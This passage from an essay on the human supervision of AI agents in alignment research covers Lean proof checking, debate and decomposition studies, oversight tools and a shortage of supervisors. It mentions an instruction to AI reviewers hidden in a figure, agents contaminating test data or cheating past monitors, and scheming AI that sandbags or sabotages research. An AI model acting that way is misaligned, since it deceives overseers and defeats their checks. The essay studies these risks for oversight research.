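Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. A person presumably put it there, but an agent whose goal is a good review could do the same.

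### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, an ordinary computer program can check proofs. People or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs in the programming language Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 gave mathematicians far more to read than they could manage. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal check in Lean. Another mathematician found even reading the abstracts overwhelming, as they filled about 40 pages.

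The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI revised 14 others. About 45 per cent of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A complete Lean proof could not have contained such an error. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

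When Lean accepts a proof, a reader can skip the proof and study only the theorem's statement, which may be a few lines instead of a hundred pages. According to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), people then only have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

Xena gives an example of a wrong statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type for natural numbers, which includes zero. The resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as meaningful, although nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake, a statement that is too easy to prove, would be worse for a supervisor. If an agent added an assumption that no numbers satisfy, it could immediately produce a valid but worthless proof of the theorem.

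The code may also prove something other than the main result. Among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily be misled.

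Even the formal statement of a problem can be too long to check comfortably. One for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that experts have not yet added to Lean's trusted library.

A checker also does not show whether a theorem is worth reading. A month after the release, most people the set theorist Asaf Karagila had talked to were in no particular rush to read the manuscripts (Karagila, *Blog posts from 2026*, 2026).

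The sycophancy researcher can automate some smaller checks, but she cannot ask for a proof that her chatbot will be honest, because nobody can define honesty precisely enough to write the theorem. A simple program could have detected that one agent's test conversations were also in its training data, which she discovered by reading the code. The program would have missed test conversations that the agent had only reworded, unless somebody had first decided how similar a test conversation could be to a training conversation.

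### Decomposition and debate

Scalable oversight methods are meant for claims that no program can check. For example, an agent might report that its training method will make the released chatbot less sycophantic, but the researcher doesn't have time to examine the whole project.

With decomposition, an AI system divides the claim into smaller questions:

- Did the score rise by more than it varies between identical runs?
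- Did the agent keep the test conversations out of the training data?
- Does the trained model still agree with users who are right?
- Do the test conversations resemble those in which real users look for agreement?

The researcher, or other agents, can answer the first three by looking at data. She can then spend most of her time on the fourth.

In a debate, one AI system defends the agent's claim and another attacks it. The attacker looks for the most damaging flaw, for example that the users in the tests state their mistaken belief only once, while real users often repeat it. The defender replies, and the two continue until the researcher can settle the dispute by reading a few transcripts. Debate saves the researcher time if the attacker finds the most damaging flaw, and it gives the right answer if a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

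*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large test with human judges. Its 507 participants, recruited online, chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Some participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong.

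| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Reading a debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Reading a debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Reading a debate made people more accurate, but having a single adviser did not. A supervisor who reads only an agent's own report is in much the same position as the people with one adviser. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, though, because the people who read a debate started out right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options. Some of the improvement could have come from people who gave up a false belief and then guessed.

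A supervisor could be right more often by relying only on confident judgements. After a debate, judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right 75 per cent of the time. These were only 28 per cent of all judgements, so she would need another way to settle the rest.

In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges using AI debate assessed claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1 per cent of the time. The judges in both studies assessed factual claims with known answers, whereas a claim about a future model's behaviour has no known answer. An alignment researcher would also know far more about the subject than these judges did.

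Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI system would save more time, but the results are inconsistent. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a format closer to research review, in which one AI system writes its own answer and a critic may agree or disagree with it. The study used no human judges.

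*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition on 122 questions that GPT-5-mini had been least confident about. The model split each question into about nine parts, answered them, and passed the ones it was unsure of to people recruited online. It then combined the answers.

Decomposition, or splitting a question into parts, raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a web search. It lowered accuracy by 42 points on graduate-level science questions and made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Each of these figures comes from only a few questions. On the long texts, people received only 0.5 per cent of the parts, so most of that gain probably came from the AI's own answers.

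The failure on deception is the most relevant to alignment. When an AI might have been acting suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model divided the task into questions about gardening and included none about whether the AI was being deceptive. A supervisor who uses decomposition therefore has to check the list of questions as well as the answers.

Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to using these methods for safety assessments. The first is that some of the smaller questions will still require judgement. In the sycophancy example, experts could disagree about whether the test conversations resemble real ones. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

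They also object that the answers are hard to put back together. Debate usually treats a claim as a logical argument, which holds if every step does. In the sycophancy example, the answers are probabilities that affect each other. If the test conversations are unrealistic, a higher score is weaker evidence, and so is the finding that the model still agrees with users who are right. A safety assessment would have to combine many more such answers. Engineers have proposed drawing a network of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but the network can include only connections that somebody already knows about.

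### Interfaces and summaries

A supervisor may understand the research but be unable to see what her agents are doing. The June 2026 agenda for human-guided agentic research concentrates on this problem. Its questions are how to get accurate records of agents' work, how to display them, and which concepts would help people reason about many lines of research at once. It proposes that people step in at important decisions instead of reviewing the finished product, and it calls for user studies to find out which tools help.

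The author expects people to want to supervise agents even if the agents acquire good research taste, since nobody would hire a human researcher and then leave the work unchecked for months. A reader objected that agents with good taste and honest reports would not need a special interface, and that tools built around the faults of current models soon become obsolete. The comparison with human researchers is a good reason to keep checking agents' work, but not necessarily to build new tools for doing so.

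Early experience with such tools is discouraging. In an online discussion of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, one participant described prototypes in which every project had a "contract" stating its hypothesis and what the agent must deliver, and every result had a one-click script to rerun it. The display also showed which datasets and assumptions several projects shared, so that a fault in one dataset would cast doubt on every project that used it. Showing these overlaps seems a sensible response to correlated evidence, but the builder had not yet found a version useful enough to replace an ordinary way of working with agents.

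In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people using the common display that lists an agent's steps with summaries in between. Participants missed small errors with large effects. A redesign that focused on the steps gave them useful context but could also encourage them to trust the agent too much.

Simple instructions to the agents may help more. One interpretability researcher told agents to report their data without interpreting it, and found that they jumped to conclusions less often. The researcher still had to send agents back to the project's documentation about a quarter of the time.

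Other tools help people choose what to read. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) presents a visual interface for finding the AI-written papers that deserve a closer look. In its example, an AI reviewer gave most papers middling scores, so the scores alone were little help in choosing between them. The example did not test whether people chose better with the interface.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious way to reduce the amount people have to read, called compactification. An agent would periodically run a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research had found. For example, after 300 experiments with different kinds of training data, it might run one clean experiment on the two features of the data that had mattered most. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. More accurate predictions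 would indicate that the new studies had captured the original findings better. People could check the new studies carefully, and a safety assessment would have fewer pieces of evidence to combine.

Nobody has yet shown that this works. The score would also measure how well the new studies represent the old ones, not whether the old ones were right. If all 300 experiments relied on the same flawed test, a perfect compression would preserve the mistake. And if the agent making the predictions shared the original agents' assumptions, it could predict their conclusions even if the new studies didn't state those assumptions, so a human reader would miss what she most needed to question.

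### When AI reviewers share blind spots

Most of these methods use AI systems to check other AI systems, and the system reviewing the work may make the same mistakes as the system that produced it. Using different models helps. In Litvak's test with planted errors, a commercial review tool found the most errors that no other system caught, though it was expensive per error found.

Carro and colleagues found a similar benefit when they had panels of three AI judges discuss a debate. When all three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 26 per cent of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18 per cent of the time. With a mixture of models, the figures were 19 and 26 per cent, so lone judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not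 significantly improve their accuracy.

Different models can still overlook the same thing, as Litvak's AI reviewers did with seven omissions. A fixed format like the mini-paper might help, because a reviewer can see when a required item is missing, but it would not help with information that nobody had thought to require.

An AI reviewer could also ask a person for help whenever it is unsure, but this works only if it tends to be less confident when it is wrong. On the deception tests in Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not predict whether it was right. These were also among the tests where the model's mistakes differed most from people's, so human help would have been especially valuable.

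A supervisor can avoid this problem by reading a random sample of the work the AI reviewers have passed. Suppose she read 50 of the 1,562 methods that Chen and colleagues' monitors did not flag as cheating, and found no cheating. She could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of them involved cheating, but that could still mean about 90 undetected cases. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, she would have to read about 300. Both figures assume she would recognise cheating when she saw it.

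## Will there be enough people able to supervise?

All of these methods still depend on people who can recognise a bad result, and the field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety at 67 organisations. That total includes some work on security and forecasting, so the number doing alignment research is smaller.

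The estimate is rough. Its author guessed the number of staff at each organisation from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and did not count employees who work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that the author had only ever revised past years' figures upward, and inferred that the real total could be 50 to 100 per cent higher, at 900 to 1,200 people.

The total was growing by about 21 per cent a year, fast enough to double in a little over three and a half years. At OpenAI, agent activity per researcher grew elevenfold in five months of 2026.

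Even a precise total would not show how many of these people can lead research, which seems to be the scarcer skill. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. But in late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that there were too few senior people to supervise the newcomers. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, so organisations look for people who need little supervision, even when they have money to hire more.

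Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, described the same limit in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year and that one manager there managed 18 people. A team growing that fast has to consider whether each new person is worth the extra management.

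Research managers, who help other people's projects succeed, are also hard to find. Kidd explains in 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that the job requires people skills, management experience and some knowledge of the research, and that most people drawn to AI safety would rather do research themselves. *AI safety undervalues founders* adds that the field drives away some people who build organisations by giving more status to researchers and prolific writers. Its author admits to a conflict of interest as a founder and to having less evidence than the claims deserve.

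Much of the evidence for this shortage comes from MATS, which trains researchers and employs research managers, so it has an interest in the conclusion. MATS also describes its report as a synthesis of impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative study. But so many employers are unlikely to be wrong about which of their own jobs are hard to fill.

### What a research manager does

Three current and former research managers at MATS say their job varies by researcher. Some researchers want to discuss technical details, others need help with planning, and others need someone to talk to about the stress of an intensive programme. Parts of the job probably carry over to supervising agents.

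| Part of the job | With human researchers | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Divide the project into tasks and agree on goals | Much the same |
| Tracking progress | Follow about six people's projects | Much the same, but with faster changes |
| Finding hidden problems | Draw out what somebody has not mentioned | Compare the report with the logs |
| Communication | Help researchers and mentors understand each other | Write down background that the agent lacks |
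| Personal support | Help with stress, motivation and careers | Little or no equivalent |

Researchers at MATS estimate that they get 18 per cent more done because of their research manager. A manager with six researchers would therefore add about as much work as one more researcher (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). The manager who made this calculation thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the figures can be taken at face value.

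At MATS, however, a mentor also judges the research, which is why 80,000 Hours can say that a good research manager does not need to be a great researcher. Someone supervising agents on their own has to do the mentor's job as well. Hiring experienced project managers could free senior researchers from planning and tracking, but somebody would still have to notice when an experiment cannot answer its question.

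### Does expertise still help?

Anthropic's study of 400,000 coding sessions suggests that agents work less well for people who know little about the subject, which would make supervisors harder to find. A Claude model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and which of the two tended to correct the other. The rating measured expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert.

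A novice's prompt typically led to five actions by Claude and an expert's to 12, and the gap in output length was wider. Much of this difference came from factors other than expertise, such as the kind of work people chose. Once Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the expertise scale went with 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 per cent more actions and 63 per cent more output.

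Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a success as verified if there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15 per cent of sessions, and users at intermediate level or above in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

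The small gap between intermediates and experts is encouraging, because a working knowledge of a subject takes much less time to acquire than mastery. But the ratings of expertise and success both came from a model reading the same transcript. If a session went badly and Claude had to correct the user, that may have made the user look like a novice. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

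The people MATS interviewed saw a larger advantage for senior engineers, who recognise badly designed code and send it back. Juniors often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Both accounts could be accurate, since badly designed code can pass its tests. Similarly, in research, an intermediate supervisor might get an agent to finish an experiment as often as an expert would, but miss that its conclusion does not follow.

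### Does delegation weaken the skills it requires?

People learn to spot bad code partly by writing and fixing their own. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the resulting worry the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires coding skills that people may lose by using it. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them.

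One employee explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of irrelevant documents and code, but that this reading teaches how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the person learns less. Some engineers now occasionally work without Claude to maintain their skills. Others were unconcerned. One said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn faster, and another admitted to losing skills but no longer needed them.

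The survey did not measure anyone's skills. It was not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part. Controlled experiments give better evidence, at least about learning.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI chat assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to PPC Land. AI users did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor most needs when an agent's code is wrong. The group without AI probably did better on these questions because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

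The results depended heavily on how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
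| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who scored best may have been more eager to learn. Still, the first and last rows are worth comparing because both groups let the AI write the code. Asking about it afterwards took less than five extra minutes.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar trade-off among 55 programming students. Those with AI scored 89 per cent on a coding assessment, compared with 69 per cent for those without. Two days later, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The AI group also did worse on a broader retention quiz. That gap was already there at the end of the session and did not grow, so these students seem to have learned less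 rather than forgotten faster. Supervisors need to know what code does, even if they don't memorise it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), which tested coding agents instead of a chat assistant, also found that students could finish tasks without understanding the code.

The largest trials used simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then all did the last three without it. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these last problems, compared with 74 per cent for the others. But the rule for excluding weak participants may have favoured the group without AI. With a fairer rule and 585 people, the AI group solved 71 per cent and the other group 77 per cent. People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65 per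 cent, while those who asked for hints scored 76 per cent, about the same as people who had no AI.

These experiments measured learning or practice over a short period, mostly among students and paid online participants. None followed experienced researchers through months of delegation. The evidence is therefore fairly good that beginners who hand over their work learn less from it, but the evidence that experts will lose existing skills is weaker and includes experts' own impressions.

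### Where will senior researchers come from?

Future supervisors may be harder to train if beginners learn less when agents do the work, and there may also be fewer jobs to train them in. MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior staff who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable, and Kidd expects the greatest demand to be for people who can manage others, but neither role is an obvious first job.

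A single organisation may gain by giving its junior work to agents and hiring senior researchers from elsewhere. If every organisation does this, nobody trains their replacements. Mentoring may also decline less visibly. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad about getting fewer questions from junior colleagues, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

How much this matters depends on how long people will be needed. In January 2026, Kidd treated 2033 as a reasonable central estimate for human-level AI, with a 20 per cent chance of it arriving by 2028. The median MATS participant is 27 and could be an experienced research leader by 2033. If AI can do the supervising by 2028, most of the people who will ever supervise it are already in the field. In that case, retraining experienced researchers from other fields would help more than recruiting students.

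### Proposed responses

Africa recommends that funders stop paying for people to run well-specified experiments, which agents can increasingly do, and spend the money on senior researchers with good judgement and on tools that let them direct more work. This makes sense for people who already have that judgement, but MATS's interviews suggest there are few of them to hire, and earlier researchers learned partly by running routine experiments. Africa would still fund open-ended technical projects, which could preserve some of that training. For example, a junior researcher could design an exploratory experiment, have an agent write the code, and then have to explain the result.

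People could also learn to supervise by practising. Kidd advises researchers who mainly run experiments to learn to manage both people and AI systems. A trainee with several agents would see the results of many more experiments than one who wrote all the code herself. Shen and Tamkin's findings suggest that she should also have to explain the agents' code, and she could write down her predictions before reading their results. A senior researcher would have to correct her conclusions, so training new supervisors would at first leave less time for supervising agents.

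AI might do some of this teaching. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers at one company wrote significantly better prompts after an hour with an AI tutor that guided them with questions. The study did not compare the tutor with ordinary teaching or test whether the improvement lasted. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which GPT-4 harmed school students' later performance in mathematics, while a version designed as a tutor did less harm. The design of the assistant therefore matters, but avoiding harm does not show that an assistant can produce good researchers faster.

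The best argument that AI will help people learn judgement faster is that people improve when they quickly find out whether they were right. If an agent runs an experiment overnight, a trainee can learn by morning whether her guess about a training method was correct. But she can't get such quick feedback on whether ten reassuring studies are enough to show that a new model is safe to release, because her mentor doesn't know the answer either.

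*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to automating alignment research. It rejects the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with the risks from more capable AI. Some forecasters have used this assumption to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to 12 months. The paper argues that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

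The hiring figures support this for research that people have to judge. At 21 per cent a year, the field would grow by only 10 to 21 per cent during such a period. A team that tripled every year would grow faster, but its new members would need supervision too. Money would not remove every obstacle, since MATS found that some large organisations had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount limits. The argument is weaker for problems that can be scored automatically, where a few people at Anthropic directed nine agents to a strong result in five days. For the harder questions, organisations would have to find and train most of their supervisors before the critical period began.

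## What are the options if AI advances faster than people can check alignment work?

How soon organisations will need human supervisors depends on how fast AI improves. Anthropic's models now seem to be improving about twice as fast as they did in 2024 and most of 2025. This would matter less if alignment research had sped up by the same amount, but it may speed up less because people have to judge more of it.

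### Does limited supervision slow alignment more than capabilities?

Capabilities research, which aims to make models better at tasks, often has a clear measure of success and gives quick results. A team changes how it trains a model, runs a benchmark and sees whether the score rose. Agents can do this hundreds of times before anyone reads a result. In alignment, people more often have to decide what a result means before they can build on it. Suppose human judgement makes up 5 per cent of the work in capabilities research and 30 per cent in alignment. Infinitely fast agents could then make capabilities research 20 times as fast, but alignment research only 3.3 times as fast.

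Slow feedback could widen the gap. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an agent could train a model in about half an hour, read its score and try something better. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked unattended for three days, a researcher can make about ten successive attempts in a month. She can run many attempts at once, but then she can't use the results of one to improve the others. Some serious failures, such as an agent gradually abandoning its instructions during a long project, may take this long to appear.

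Carlsmith replies that evaluation problems can slow the automation of capabilities research too, but he doubts that alignment researchers can count on companies to solve these problems in time. AI may automate capabilities research well before it automates science in general, so better ways of evaluating difficult research could arrive too late. Scheming would also make the comparison less useful, because an AI with a hidden objective could do honest work on capabilities and poor work on alignment.

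The best public evidence on the speed of capabilities research is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data over about 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews with staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to the findings Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

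Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this, and METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

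METR's findings concern well-specified tasks. They also do not show that alignment research has fallen behind, because nobody has a comparable measure of its speed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether automation brings aligned AI closer. But their agents had quick and fairly reliable feedback on ten alignment failures, so at least part of the field can speed up in the same way as capabilities research.

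A company could better judge whether its checks are keeping up with AI progress by recording how long its staff take to assess each new model to a fixed standard, and how many important questions they leave open. If models arrived faster while the list of open questions grew, that would be good evidence that the checks were falling further behind.

### Saving people's attention for what agents cannot check

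One response is to automate research on problems where progress can be scored well and leave the rest to people. Chen and colleagues give three reasons to start with familiar failures such as sycophancy. First, public benchmarks exist for them. Second, progress depends on researchers who slowly propose methods, run experiments and check the results. Third, automation is comparatively safe because methods are judged by a test chosen in advance, which leaves less room for flawed human judgement.

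Under Carlsmith's plan to automate experimental work first, agents could also test scalable oversight methods, study how models behave on tasks that people cannot check, and look for ways to detect scheming. Even if the agents did not find a way to align a more capable model, they could produce evidence that building it would be dangerous.

A company can also add supervision capacity by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). They include several of its most senior capabilities leads. This is a large number for such a small field, but some will work on security rather than alignment, and those who join alignment teams will need time to learn which results to distrust.

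This response depends on people saving enough time on scored problems to keep up with unscored ones. Suppose a team spends 60 per cent of its review time on scored problems and automates all of that review. It can then spend 2.5 times as long reviewing unscored research. If the amount of unscored research doubles every three months, the team will use up the extra time in about four months.

It also assumes that people can separate the two kinds of work. This is only partly true, because people have to choose benchmarks and decide which side effects to measure for every new failure.

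If methods that passed every held-out test regularly failed once models were released, that would be evidence against this approach, because people would have to return to the problems they thought they had automated. The case for it would also be weaker if experts with plenty of time still could not agree about the unscored questions. Baig and colleagues' researchers agreed more often after discussing proposals, so extra time helps with some judgements, but nobody has shown that it helps with questions such as whether a future model will scheme.

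### Handing judgement to AI

People could instead let AI systems decide which research to believe, once those systems had earned enough trust. Carlsmith describes a complete hand-off, which leaves people no meaningful role. People could also hand off less, letting AI settle most questions but keeping the final decision on whether to release a model.

Carlsmith sets out three conditions for automating alignment research safely. People must be able to evaluate the research, including the part that neither experiments nor formal proofs can check. They must prevent the AI from scheming against them, or get safe, expert-level work from it even if it is scheming. And they must provide enough time, data, computing power and staff. He wrote these conditions for research that people may still be checking. A hand-off would presumably have to meet at least the same standard, since people would no longer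 catch mistakes.

The condition on scheming is especially demanding. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or sandbag, meaning hold back its best ideas. Even reviewers who could perfectly distinguish good research from bad would not know which ideas it had withheld. Carlsmith thinks scheming might never arise in the models people want to use, or that people might learn to detect or prevent it. He finds the idea of relying on a scheming AI "quite scary". Doing so would probably require strong ways of judging the research itself, so it would save little supervision.

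To decide whether an AI deserves trust, people need evidence about its judgement, which they must also evaluate. Suppose a company gives an AI a hundred past questions whose answers are now known. For one question, the company might describe the method that Wen and colleagues' agents found on small models and ask whether it would work with Anthropic's production training system. The right answer is that it made no clear difference. The AI must not have seen that result in training.

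If the AI answered 95 of the hundred questions correctly, people would know it was good at predicting things they could eventually check. They would still have to decide whether that record was a reason to trust its claim that a much more capable model has no hidden goals. They could not settle this by asking the AI, because its reliability on such claims is what they want to know.

An AI would disagree with human experts whether its judgement was worse than theirs or better, so comparing it with them wouldn't solve the problem. People would need some other way to find out who was right, at least for a sample of the disagreements.

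This response is attractive because people would not have to read more as agents produced more. A small team could spend months studying one AI judge, which might then assess thousands of results. The approach assumes that people who cannot adequately check thousands of results can still make a few very good judgements. It also assumes that they can repeat the process often enough, since evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. If successors arrive twice as often, people have half as long to study each one.

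Several findings would count against handing judgement over to AI. An AI judge might do well on past questions but miss errors that researchers had deliberately planted in new work. It might behave differently when it recognised a test. Experts might also fail to agree, before seeing the results, on what track record would justify trusting it. But the case for giving an AI more responsibility would become much stronger if it repeatedly made surprising but correct predictions about more capable models.

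### Slowing development

The remaining option is to slow the development of more capable models so that people have longer to check them. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that the industry should improve models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation for companies at or near the frontier of AI. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities had grown without matching improvements in safety and security.

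Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent models from building their successors, one after another, without human intervention or understanding.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research, though safety and security teams may use it. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company could extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory.

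*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much these measures would delay certain milestones.

| Measure | Milestone | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Wait 14 days with each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
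| Wait 14 days with each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days with each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Wait 60–90 days with each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. It is much shorter than six weeks because the company's other research continues during the delay. The estimates for the longer waiting period are generous because they assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. All these estimates depend on an uncertain model of future progress.

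Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the forecast, because the delay can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

The delay also gives people six more weeks to check existing research, but they may still not catch up. The illustrative team of 20 reviewers can check 50 results a week while agents produce 500, so in six weeks they would check 300 results and the agents would produce another 3,000. Slowing development therefore helps most if people use the time to check a few important findings well, build better tests or train more supervisors. The 14-day rule gives safety teams a short period to use the newest model while capabilities researchers cannot, but the agents that safety teams run on it will also produce more work for people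 to check.

Some rules also take more judgement to enforce than others. Once officials have decided which models and which research a waiting period covers, they only have to check dates to enforce it. To enforce a safety threshold, somebody has to decide whether a model's safeguards have improved enough, which takes the same scarce judgement that the slowdown is supposed to free up. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want a similar test, in which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

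Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. He expects disputes over blocking models to be unavoidable, given the state of the science of risk assessment, but he would still rather let the government block models than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the makers of many small, customised models cannot. Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of this objection. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, so lawmakers might later extend the rules to smaller developers,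 and the objection would then stand.

Sacks had already objected in August to testing models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing it to queueing for a driving licence and predicting that China would win. Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A rule that delayed them by 3.5 to 5 months could use up much of that lead, which is one reason Amodei also supports tighter export controls on advanced chips.

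Others doubt that outsiders could tell whether a company had slowed down. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date of its training run and the new one. The post accepts that something changed, because the company had also described a delay in its securities filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. This can be hard to decide. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful for building the next model.

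Embedded evaluators could check such decisions, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also worries that companies could meet requirements for tests and risk reports without taking them seriously.

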